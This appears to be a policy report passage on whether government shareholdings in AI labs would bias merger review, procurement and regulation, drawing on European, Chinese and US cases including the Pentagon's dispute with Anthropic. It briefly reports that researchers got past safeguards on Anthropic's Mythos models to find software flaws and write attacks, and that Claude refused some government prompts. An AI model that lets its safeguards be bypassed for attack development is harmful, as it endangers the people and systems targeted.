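National governments in Europe have often taken sides in takeovers, even though the European Commission reviews the largest ones. Dinc and Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied 415 bids for large companies in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They searched newspapers for the reactions of prime ministers and cabinet members, and classed each government as supporting the bid, opposing it or staying neutral.

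Governments stayed neutral in the great majority of cases, but they were about 15 percentage points more likely to oppose a foreign buyer than a domestic one, and about 14 points less likely to support it. The bias was stronger in countries with strong far-right parties and weak governments. Government opposition stopped some foreign bids and discouraged foreign companies from making others in the same country.

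One possible defense is that governments opposed deals that would have damaged the rest of the industry. Alcalde and Powell tested this in *Government Intervention in European Mergers and Acquisitions*, using the share prices of 1,574 competitors of the target companies. They compared 18 deals that governments opposed between 1997 and 2017 with 30 that governments did not oppose. If investors had expected an opposed deal to hurt the target's competitors, those competitors' shares should have fallen when the buyer announced it.

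Competitors' shares did not fall. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, they rose 0.01 percent, effectively zero, over the five days around the announcement of an opposed deal, and 0.90 percent for the other deals. Alcalde and Powell think investors guessed that governments would intervene. Their result gives little support to the industry defense, though a government might have had other good reasons to object, such as the security of its energy supply.

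None of these studies isolates the effect of a minority state shareholding. Dinc and Erel tested whether the buyer was foreign, not whether the government owned shares in one of the companies. Their result still shows that governments will interfere in mergers without the financial motive that shares provide. If France opposed an American takeover of Mistral, that would fit the European pattern whether or not Bpifrance owned shares. Favoritism toward either OpenAI or Anthropic would be easier to connect to a stake, since both are American.

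State ownership can also give a government a domestic alternative to a foreign buyer. In February 2006, the Italian energy company Enel was preparing a bid for Suez, a private French utility. The French prime minister announced that Suez would instead merge with Gaz de France, which was about 80 percent state-owned. *Non-Intervention and the “Internal” Intervention Alternative*, a chapter on such cases, calls this internal intervention. It found no direct government interference in 131 of the cross-border deals it covered, about 63 percent, but in a few of those 131 the government had encouraged a domestic merger to keep a foreign buyer out.

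The European Commission reviewed the Gaz de France merger and made the companies sell businesses in Belgium before they could go ahead. The French state could arrange the deal but not approve it. In the United States, the president could both encourage a merger between OpenAI and another lab and appoint the officials who reviewed it.

The Commission has faced accusations of favoritism too. In *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick examined more than 5,000 mergers and found no evidence that the Commission was systematically harder on foreign buyers. This may be partly because the Commission belongs to no single member state and holds no shares in the companies it usually reviews.

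### When two state-owned firms count as one

Merger authorities also have to decide whether companies with the same government owner are competitors. If they already count as one company, a merger between them changes little.

The leading European example is a 2015 agreement to develop three nuclear power plants in Britain. The partners were EDF, a French utility that was about 85 percent state-owned, and China General Nuclear Power (CGN). The Chinese central government owned 90 percent of CGN through SASAC, the agency that holds its shares in large companies. The EU could review the deal only if each partner had more than €250 million in annual sales in the EU. CGN's own sales were too small, but the total would be large enough if reviewers included the sales of other companies that SASAC controlled.

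To decide *Case M.7850* (2016), the European Commission asked whether CGN set its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could coordinate CGN's commercial conduct with that of other state companies. CGN pointed to a Chinese law on separating government from business, said it shared no directors with SASAC, and cited a policy against giving confidential information to other state companies.

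The Commission was not convinced, because SASAC could choose senior managers and supervise investment plans. The Chinese government had also told nuclear companies to form an alliance, partly to stop them from competing too hard for foreign customers. The Commission therefore counted all of SASAC's energy companies as one when deciding whether the EU had jurisdiction. The sales of one of them, ChemChina, were enough to establish it. The Commission then cleared the deal.

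A passive 5 percent stake would almost certainly fail this test, because it gives the government no power to appoint a lab's managers or approve its budget. Merger officials would treat OpenAI and Intel as separate companies, though the US government gains when either does well. So merger law, like most of the competitive neutrality texts, would not cover the government's conflict of interest.

The Sanders fund, with half the votes at every large lab, would be a harder case. The bill forbids it to coordinate how the labs compete, but under the European test, having the power to do so also matters. If several labs counted as one company, their combined sales would bring more of their acquisitions under review. But Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* notes that EU competition law might not apply to a merger between companies that already form a single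 unit, so mergers between the labs could escape review. That seems unlikely because private investors would still own half of each lab, but Congress could prevent the argument by stating that the labs remain separate companies.

### China's merger reviews

China's merger regulator reviews mergers involving companies that its own government owns, and it rarely intervenes in any merger. According to *China Merger Control*, it reviewed 5,781 mergers from 2008 to 2023, blocking three and attaching conditions to 61, about 1.1 percent in total. These totals do not separate state-owned companies from private ones, and companies abandoned some other deals before the regulator decided. Sokol (2013), in *Merger Control Under China's Anti-Monopoly Law*, surveyed competition lawyers partly to learn about deals that companies had considered but never attempted.

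None of the three blocked deals involved a Chinese state-owned company. One was Coca-Cola's attempt to buy Huiyuan, a private juice maker, and another was a merger between two private video-game streaming companies.

The third looks more like protection of a state firm. In 2014 China blocked a plan by three European container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, to share ships on major routes. American and European regulators had let the plan go ahead. It would have put pressure on COSCO, a shipping company that the Chinese government owned. But the three lines had about 47 percent of the capacity between Asia and Europe, a good reason for any regulator to worry, and Maersk and MSC were able to start a smaller alliance the next year.

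China's state-owned companies have merged with little visible resistance from the regulator. China Unicom and China Netcom combined in 2008, shortly after the merger law took effect, reportedly without notifying the regulator. In 2015 the regulator let CSR and CNR, which together made nearly all of China's trains, combine with no published conditions. The government had wanted the merger because the two were underbidding each other for foreign contracts. This seems a fairly clear case of a state putting its interests as an owner ahead of competition, although Chinese railways are also state-owned and could bargain with a single supplier.

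There is at least one exception. When General Electric and Shenhua, a state-owned coal company, formed a joint venture in 2011, the regulator barred them from using Shenhua's control of coal supplies to push customers into licensing the venture's technology.

CSR and CNR belonged to the central government, so their treatment provides little evidence about the effect of a 5 percent stake. Chinese data on smaller stakes could become more useful. *The 2007 anti monopoly law of China facing efficacy challenges* (Wang and Clifford, 2021) describes how state companies have been investing in private firms since 2020. A researcher could compare merger reviews of private companies before and after they received state money, but would first need to find out who really owned each company.

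### Who wins government contracts

The best-known studies of favoritism in government purchasing measure political connections, not shareholdings. Goldman, Rocholl and So studied large American companies with former politicians and officials on their boards. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, companies with Republican connections were more likely to have a large increase in federal contracts, while those with Democratic connections were more likely to have a large decrease.

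Schoenherr (2019) studied South Korea after the 2007 presidential election. The new president put people from his own social networks in charge of state-owned companies, which then gave more contracts to private firms whose chief executives came from the same networks. Those firms did worse work and had more cost increases. Both studies suggest that officials can steer contracts despite formal bidding rules, though neither tests whether a government's owning shares in a supplier leads them to do so.

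Federal car purchases are a small comparison closer to the subject. In spring 2009, the General Services Administration used stimulus money to order 17,205 fuel-efficient vehicles: 7,924 from Ford, 6,348 from General Motors and 2,933 from Chrysler. The Treasury was then giving GM and Chrysler the loans they needed to survive and was about to become a shareholder in both. Officials could have helped the government's investments by buying fewer Fords, but Ford received 46 percent of the orders even though GM sold more vehicles in the United States that year. Toyota and Honda got no orders because the administration had promised to buy from American companies. Dinc and Erel found the same preference for domestic companies in takeovers.

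The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, the rare-earth company, combined an investment in shares with a minimum price for one of MP's products, a guaranteed buyer for its magnets, guaranteed earnings and a loan. Datta argues that backing MP without a competition risked crowding out firms such as Niron Magnetics, a Minnesota startup whose magnets need no rare earths. The government later took a stake in another magnet company, Vulcan Elements, so it was not simply protecting MP from competitors. But a startup without a government stake still has to compete with companies that have government money and guaranteed sales.

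### Rocket motors

In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, which makes rocket motors. The deal closed on April 23, according to L3Harris (2026). The Pentagon received a preferred security that will convert into ordinary shares when the business goes public, and warrants to buy more. L3Harris planned to list the business in the second half of the year, and by June it had renamed it Axyv and hired banks to arrange the share sale, as BFM Bourse's *L3Harris prépare l'introduction en Bourse de sa division de missiles Axyv* reported.

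L3Harris and Northrop Grumman have long dominated American production of these motors, according to Forecast International's *Pentagon to Invest $1 billion in L3Harris Rocket Motor Business* (2026). The Pentagon has a conflict of interest because it buys missiles that use both companies' motors but is set to own shares in only one of the businesses. New orders for that business before its listing would presumably raise the price investors were willing to pay, and many of those orders come from the Pentagon.

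Defense One (2026) reported that L3Harris's chief executive, Chris Kubasik, told investors the Pentagon would have no board seats and no influence over management. He called the deal "just an economic investment", but an economic interest is enough to affect the Pentagon's choice of supplier.

Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, defended the deal by saying the department used to write checks to expand the defense industry "with no promise of return", according to Aviation Week (2026). That is a good reason to ask for shares in exchange for public money, but it doesn't explain how officials will choose between L3Harris and Northrop. Duffey also declined to say what percentage of the business the Pentagon would own.

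Northrop did not publicly object. Its spokesperson talked about the company's investments and fast deliveries, according to The American Bazaar. Others gave warnings, including Gautam Khanna, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who thought competitors could be at a disadvantage. Northrop's restraint is only weak evidence that it expects fair treatment, because it depends on the Pentagon for much of its business and has little to gain from a public quarrel.

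The Pentagon also has a strong reason to keep Northrop healthy, because a fire or a faulty batch at a sole supplier could halt missile production during a war. Before the L3Harris deal, the Pentagon was already funding newcomers, including Anduril. So the main risk is probably that L3Harris will win more of the close decisions, not that its rivals will lose all their work. The Pentagon's influence on some of those decisions would be hard to trace, because Lockheed Martin and RTX are the main direct buyers of the motors. A Pentagon official could mention a preferred supplier to Lockheed without signing anything.

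Boehm (2026), in *The Feds Own a $1 Billion Stake in the Military Contractor*, argued that officials would now have to think about L3Harris's share price before punishing it for a November air traffic outage that was being blamed on the company. The argument is weaker here than for rocket motors, because the Pentagon invested in the missile business, and losing an air traffic contract would mainly hurt the parent company. Still, the Pentagon would not want the parent to get into financial trouble just before the listing.

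### What followed the Intel stake

Private companies can also change their behavior when a government buys shares. Intel is the best American example so far. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, announced a $2 billion purchase of Intel shares in August 2025, four days before the government's deal. Nvidia announced a $5 billion purchase in September.

The timing makes the government's influence hard to judge. When SoftBank invested in Intel, news organizations had already reported that the government was considering a stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement in his company's partnership with Intel. He may be right, but Nvidia needed the same administration's permission to sell advanced chips to China, which gave it a reason to do business with Intel even if no official asked it to.

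New customers for Intel's factories would be better evidence than new investors. Intel designs its own chips profitably and also wants to manufacture chips for other companies. According to Datta, the manufacturing business lost more than $10 billion in 2025 and had almost no outside customers. CSIS thought the government's stake might have helped Intel raise private money, but that Intel still had a problem getting large companies to adopt its latest chips. In the first months, then, political support seems to have brought in investors more easily than customers.

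Officials had tried to help Intel before the government owned any of it. In February 2025, news organizations reported that the Trump administration had asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to consider running Intel's American factories. In September, after the government had taken its stake, the Wall Street Journal reported a plan to impose tariffs on chip companies that did not make as many chips in the United States as their customers imported. The plan would have pushed buyers toward Intel, but also toward TSMC's factories in Arizona and Samsung's in Texas, which suggests that it was not meant only to raise the value of the government's shares.

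The near-400 percent rise in Intel's shares by July 2026 is weak evidence by itself, because other chip stocks rose too. A 400 percent rise multiplies a share price by five, and a 300 percent rise multiplies it by four. If similar companies' shares had risen 300 percent, Intel would have done only 25 percent better, and better products or stronger demand could explain that.

Even the part of the rise that government backing caused would be hard to interpret. Investors might have expected officials to send customers to Intel or treat it leniently, which would be unfair to rivals. But they might also have expected the government to rescue Intel in a crisis, or thought that secure funding would allow it to finish its factories.

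Daily share prices can help separate these explanations, but only imperfectly. Intel rose 5.5 percent on the day the government announced its stake, but American shares generally rose that day because the chair of the Federal Reserve had hinted at lower interest rates. On the day of the Nvidia deal, Intel rose 23 percent, while AMD, its main competitor in processors, fell less than 1 percent. Investors apparently did not expect Intel's gain to come mostly at AMD's expense, but they were reacting to Nvidia's money and technology, not to the government's stake.

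Journalists can easily overstate how much a government stake affects a company's share price. When L3Harris shares rose about 5.5 percent on October 29, 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *L3Harris (LHX) Surges 5.5% on Earnings Beat and Rare Government Equity Stake* (2026) named the Pentagon's investment as one of two causes. The strong earnings that L3Harris reported that day explain the rise much better, because the investment had been public since January.

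The Cato Institute argues that the Intel stake probably diverted tens of billions of dollars from more deserving companies. It also says that share prices jumped at other firms after the government invested in them. Those jumps suggest that investors value government backing. But a higher share price doesn't by itself take money from competitors, because someone who buys existing Intel shares pays another investor, who can then put the money into a competitor such as AMD. The clearest diversion is the $7 billion that SoftBank and Nvidia paid for new shares, though some of that might have gone to Intel without the government's investment.

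Some private buyers might treat a government stake in OpenAI as a seal of approval, an objection David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, raised with Axios. A hospital that can't judge which of two models is safer might choose the one whose developer the government partly owns, wrongly assuming that officials have checked it more carefully.

### Buying AI models

The direct profit from a single government contract would give officials little reason to favor a lab the government partly owns. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic offer equally good models for a $1 billion contract at the same price, and OpenAI would make $300 million in profit. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI, its share of that profit would be $15 million. It could pay OpenAI up to about $16 million more than Anthropic, or 1.6 percent of the price, before it lost money by favoring OpenAI. Officials would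 have a much stronger motive if the contract led banks and foreign governments to choose OpenAI too, because that could add billions of dollars to the company's value.

Officials could favor OpenAI without banning its competitors by authorizing its products faster. A cloud service normally needs authorization from FedRAMP, a federal security program, before civilian agencies can use it, and the Pentagon has further requirements for sensitive and classified work. If OpenAI got its authorization in three months and Google in nine, agencies that needed a model before Google was authorized would buy from OpenAI. By the time Google could compete, those agencies would have trained their staff and built their software around OpenAI's models.

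Security clearances give officials another way to exclude a rival. To get the clearance it needs for classified contracts, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or by a company that already has one. A startup without a sponsor could therefore lose its chance at this work without ever receiving a refusal. Reviewers also examine foreign ownership. OpenAI has an investor from Abu Dhabi and Anthropic has one from Qatar, so officials could accept one investor and spend months studying the other. Either decision might be correct, but the reasons could be secret.

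The wording of a contract can have the same effect. A requirement for two years' experience on classified networks would exclude every lab that had not already won such work, even though it sounds sensible for a military customer. The Pentagon also buys AI through contractors, which choose a model and build it into a larger product. As with rocket motors, an official could influence that choice, and the public record would show only the contractor's decision.

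In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, when it owned no known stake in any of them. Those contracts are a useful baseline for measuring any later change in purchasing. Google and xAI could still be compared with OpenAI, but Anthropic is now a poor comparison because of its later dispute with the Pentagon. If the government bought OpenAI shares and OpenAI's portion of the spending then grew, investigators would need to check whether its models had become better or cheaper.

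Bias might show up in waiting times sooner than in spending. The government could publish the dates on which each lab applied for an authorization, answered the last security question and received a decision, without revealing anything classified. Outsiders could then compare each lab's waiting times before and after the government bought shares in OpenAI.

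## Would a government without shares treat labs more equally?

A government that owns part of OpenAI should be compared with the actual US government of 2026, which owned no known part of any frontier lab. That year, it tried to cut one lab off from all federal work and restricted the newest models of two labs. A government can therefore treat labs very differently even when it has no shares to protect.

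### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first see those limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

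In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI, which on paper treated labs equally. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use.

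Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Altman said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The labs' stated principles differed less than the government's treatment of them, although only OpenAI had agreed to the term the Pentagon wanted.

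The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that its leaders had questioned Claude's use during an operation. He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

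Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more general case for the Pentagon, arguing that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, the military cannot be sure what the supplier's software will do. That is a serious reason to buy from someone else, since a commander needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work.

### Two courts

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still said it could not trust Anthropic, but Michael had attributed much of that distrust to the company's public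 statements in his memo.

The government's other actions also weakened its case. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked about declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she struck down the designation before her. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

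On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering manipulation by "any person", whereas the law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from doing some tasks. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

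Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

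The different laws only partly explain why the courts disagreed, because both also had to decide whether the government was punishing speech. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term seems to explain well why the government excluded Claude from military systems, which is what the appeals court reviewed, but it poorly explains why the government told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

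On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By November 20, the court had not said whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

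Other parts of the government wanted to work with Anthropic all along. About two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Lin's order cites news reports that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. So the hostility came at least as much from particular officials as from any settled government policy.

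### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. The company could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from an American company. Researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, which let them look for unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

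Mayer Brown thought the concern had a factual basis but found no precedent for a license requirement that covered every foreigner worldwide. Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that officials did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI replied that in its own tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one (Fortune, 2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but he agreed to the request.

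| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Binding export control order | Request |
| Start | June 12 | June 26 |
| Effect | Anthropic withdrew models already in use | OpenAI launched to about 20 approved companies |
| First relief | June 26, Mythos 5 for trusted partners | None needed |
| End | June 30, Commerce withdrew the order | July 9, general release |
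| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The five-day difference in length is poor evidence of bias. Anthropic had the harder time, because losing a product that customers already rely on is worse than launching one late. But there were good reasons to treat the labs differently. Someone had reportedly broken the safeguards on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. OpenAI also went second, after the government had drawn up one list of trusted partners.

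The cases also suggest some consistency. Officials restricted both labs' models over the same kind of cyberattack skill and lifted both restrictions within three weeks. But Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic and discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman, and his department's testers at CAISI examined OpenAI's model before its release. If Commerce had owned shares in OpenAI that month, Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect that the shares explained the difference in treatment, and the public record would not have shown whether they did.

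### Favors through political ties

Researchers have found that governments in several countries favor politically connected companies across several kinds of regulation. Most of this work is about connections through donations, lobbying or former officials, so it gives some idea of how biased a government can be without owning shares.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compares worker deaths at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries. It counts a company as connected if a senior executive had held a high government post. The death rate at connected companies was two to three times that at unconnected ones. Many listed Chinese companies have state shareholders, but the same company's death rate was also higher when it was connected than when it wasn't, so fixed differences in ownership can't explain the pattern.

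In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies than at others. In years with one, the rates were the same. This suggests that connections helped companies skip costly precautions, but did not help them much once someone had died. The gap in deaths between connected and other companies was smaller in provinces that tied safety officials' promotions to safety targets. But companies that planned riskier work may have sought out former officials, which would explain part of the gap.

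In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang got around that problem by studying companies that had donated to candidates in very close US congressional races. Luck largely decides such races, so companies that backed a narrow winner should otherwise resemble those that backed a narrow loser.

Companies connected to the winners faced less environmental enforcement after the election. They did not pollute less, and regulators investigated them about as often as before. Officials seem to have favored them after the investigations, when deciding what action to take. A check for similar favoritism toward an AI lab would need to cover what happened to the lab after CAISI examined an incident, as well as how many incidents it examined.

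In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement*, Correia (2014) found that companies with long records of donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial fraud. When they did face it, they paid lower penalties. Companies choose whether to donate, so this design is weaker than one based on close elections. But leniency was most strongly associated with donations to politicians with power over the commission and payments to lobbyists who used to work there. If these companies were treated leniently because they behaved well, it is hard to see why they would spend their money this way.

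Yu and Yu (2011) found a similar pattern in large American frauds discovered between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to be the ones who caught them.

Connections can also hurt a company. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues studied about 7,000 requests for relief from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials granted about one in seven. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to win relief, and those that had donated to Democrats were less likely to.

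The labs have political ties of their own. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Amodei blamed Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon partly on its failure to support Trump in his internal memo. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and nobody has shown that Brockman's donation affected an official decision. Still, political ties probably make some difference in AI, as they do in other industries.

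### Officials' own shares

Officials' personal investments are a separate conflict of interest. *How Trump's 'unusual' brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an account in Trump's name made 3,642 trades in the first three months of 2026, worth between $220 million and $750 million in total. On February 10, the account sold between $5 million and $25 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Meta develops its own models.

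The White House said that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust and that there were no conflicts of interest. The Trump Organization said that outside financial institutions chose every investment without consulting the family. But NOTUS's *What Donald Trump Knows About His Stock Investments* (2026) pointed out that Trump signed a disclosure listing the trades, so he could know what he owned even if he chose none of it. Federal conflict-of-interest law mostly exempts the president, and the trades were legal.

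The president's account and the government have both owned shares in Intel. The account bought shares through March. On April 30 Trump posted that "Intel stock continues to rise", and the price went up 3 percent after hours. A favorable decision about Intel could then have benefited both the public and the president personally.

Personal shares give an official a much stronger financial motive than the government's shares do. If a decision raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion from its March valuation, an official with $1 million of OpenAI shares would gain about $12,000. A 5 percent government stake would gain $500 million, but if the government paid all of that out to the public, the official's household would get less than $4.

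Few officials could have owned shares in a frontier lab directly while OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Microsoft shares give only diluted exposure to OpenAI. If Microsoft owned a quarter of OpenAI and was worth $3 trillion, the same decision would add about $800 to a $1 million holding in Microsoft. Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's planned one make it much easier for officials to own shares in a lab directly.

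Banning officials from holding shares would not remove the government's interest in its own stake, and making that stake passive would not address the conflict created by the president's brokerage account. The personal conflict at least ends when the official sells the shares or leaves office.

### Does a stake add anything?

One reading of the 2026 record is that a stake would hardly matter. In the formula from earlier in the report, the government's fraction of every lab was zero, yet the political term P(d) was enough to produce the ban on Anthropic. A president doesn't need a financial reason to hurt a lab they dislike or help one they like.

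Equal stakes in every lab might not have protected Anthropic either. SiliconANGLE's July figure for a 5 percent stake implies that the company was worth $965 billion. If the designation had lowered that value by 2 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would have lost about $965 million. The Pentagon was already willing to replace a model that it used in military operations and that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", so a paper loss of that size probably wouldn't have stopped it.

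Owning shares can add harmful bias even if a government is already biased. Political ties can reverse at an election, but a new president with no fondness for OpenAI would still inherit the shares and a reason to want the company to do well.

A lab can also give far more through a stake than through donations. OpenAI's proposed $42.6 billion gift is about 1,700 times the Brockmans' donation. And a president can accept it openly because it goes to the public.

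Intel is the best example of the goodwill a company might gain by making the government a shareholder. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his past investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on August 22 Intel announced that the government would become a shareholder. By then Trump had stopped asking for Tan's resignation and was praising him. The meeting alone may have changed Trump's mind, but the timing is also what we would expect if the deal earned Intel goodwill.

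OpenAI's case is less suggestive. News of a proposed government stake in the company broke on July 2, and the White House cleared GPT-5.6 within a week. But Altman had told employees in June that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks" after the limited one. It came 13 days after, so the company appears to have got the schedule it already expected.

On this evidence, a president's opinion of a lab probably matters more than a 5 percent stake would, at least at first. The stake's separate effect would be easier to see when the president changed or when the government sold. If a government did take shares in OpenAI alone, the explanations predict different changes in how it treated the company compared with its rivals:

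| Event | If favor follows political ties | If shares give a lasting motive | If the gift buys goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers the shares | No change | Little change | Treatment improves |
| The government receives them | No change | Treatment improves, mostly in decisions that affect OpenAI's value | Little further change |
| A president of the other party takes office | The advantage shrinks or reverses | The advantage continues | The advantage probably fades |
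| The government sells the shares | No change | The advantage disappears | Little change |

Suppose comparable Google models waited three days longer than OpenAI's before the purchase and ten days longer afterwards. The purchase could explain at most the extra seven days. If Anthropic's waits grew and Google's did not, Anthropic's old dispute with the Pentagon would be a more likely cause than the shares.

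A government would probably buy shares in a lab it already liked, so researchers would also need to check whether OpenAI's advantage was growing before the deal. If it had been growing by two days a year, part of the later increase would have happened without the deal.

So far, much of the record from before any share purchase consists of press reports about two restrictions in June. CAISI would have to start logging its review times before the government bought shares, because nobody could collect the data for those earlier years afterwards.

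## Has separating the owner from the regulator worked?

If politicians treat labs unequally even when the state owns no shares, moving the shares to another department won't be enough to make regulation fair. The regulator also has to be able to resist political pressure. The largest test of this began in the 1990s, when European governments handed phone and energy regulation to separate agencies, as EU law required, but kept shares in many of the companies.

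### European utilities

*Capital Structure and Regulation* (Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues, 2011) examined data on 92 listed European utilities from 1994 to 2005. The paper assumes that regulators do not want a power or water company to go bankrupt, so they may allow higher prices when the company has a lot of debt. A private company can therefore borrow more to pressure its regulator. A state-controlled company has less need to, because ministers can help it directly.

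The results mostly fit the prediction. Under independent regulators, debt averaged 20.7 percent of the combined value of debt and shares at privately controlled companies and 17.8 percent at state-controlled ones. The gap was at least weakly significant in most models after adjustments for size, profits and other factors. When a privately controlled company's debt rose, prices tended to be higher two years later. At state-controlled companies, debt did not predict prices, but that test covered only 30 companies, and the prices were national figures for each industry.

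A company with no state shareholder can still pressure an independent regulator into concessions. A lab might do the same to AI testers by warning that another month's delay would leave it unable to pay for its data centers. Any estimate of favoritism toward a partly state-owned OpenAI would need to subtract the concessions a private lab could win this way.

Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, used much the same data to ask whether politicians leaned on the new regulators to help state-owned companies. They could not observe the pressure itself, so they looked at what investors would pay. Their model was roughly

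M = a₁S + a₂R + a₃(S × R) + other influences

where

- M is the market-to-book ratio, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in its accounts;
- S is the fraction of the control rights that the state holds;
- R is 1 if an independent agency regulates the company and 0 if a ministry or other part of the government does.

Under an independent regulator, the effect of state ownership is a₁ + a₃. These are the estimates for 57 energy and phone companies:

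| Countries | a₁ + a₃ | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 | Yes |
| Weaker checks on the government | 0.28 | No |
| Stronger checks on the government | −2.1 | Yes |
| Less proportional elections | 0.44 | Yes |
| More proportional elections | −0.52 | No |

Less proportional elections tend to produce single-party governments that face few vetoes. In countries with such governments, a state holding that was 10 percentage points larger was associated with a valuation ratio about 0.044 higher, or 3 percent of the average. Bortolotti and colleagues think investors expected these governments to win favorable decisions from regulators that were independent in law but not in practice. In countries with coalitions and more vetoes, state ownership was not associated with a higher valuation.

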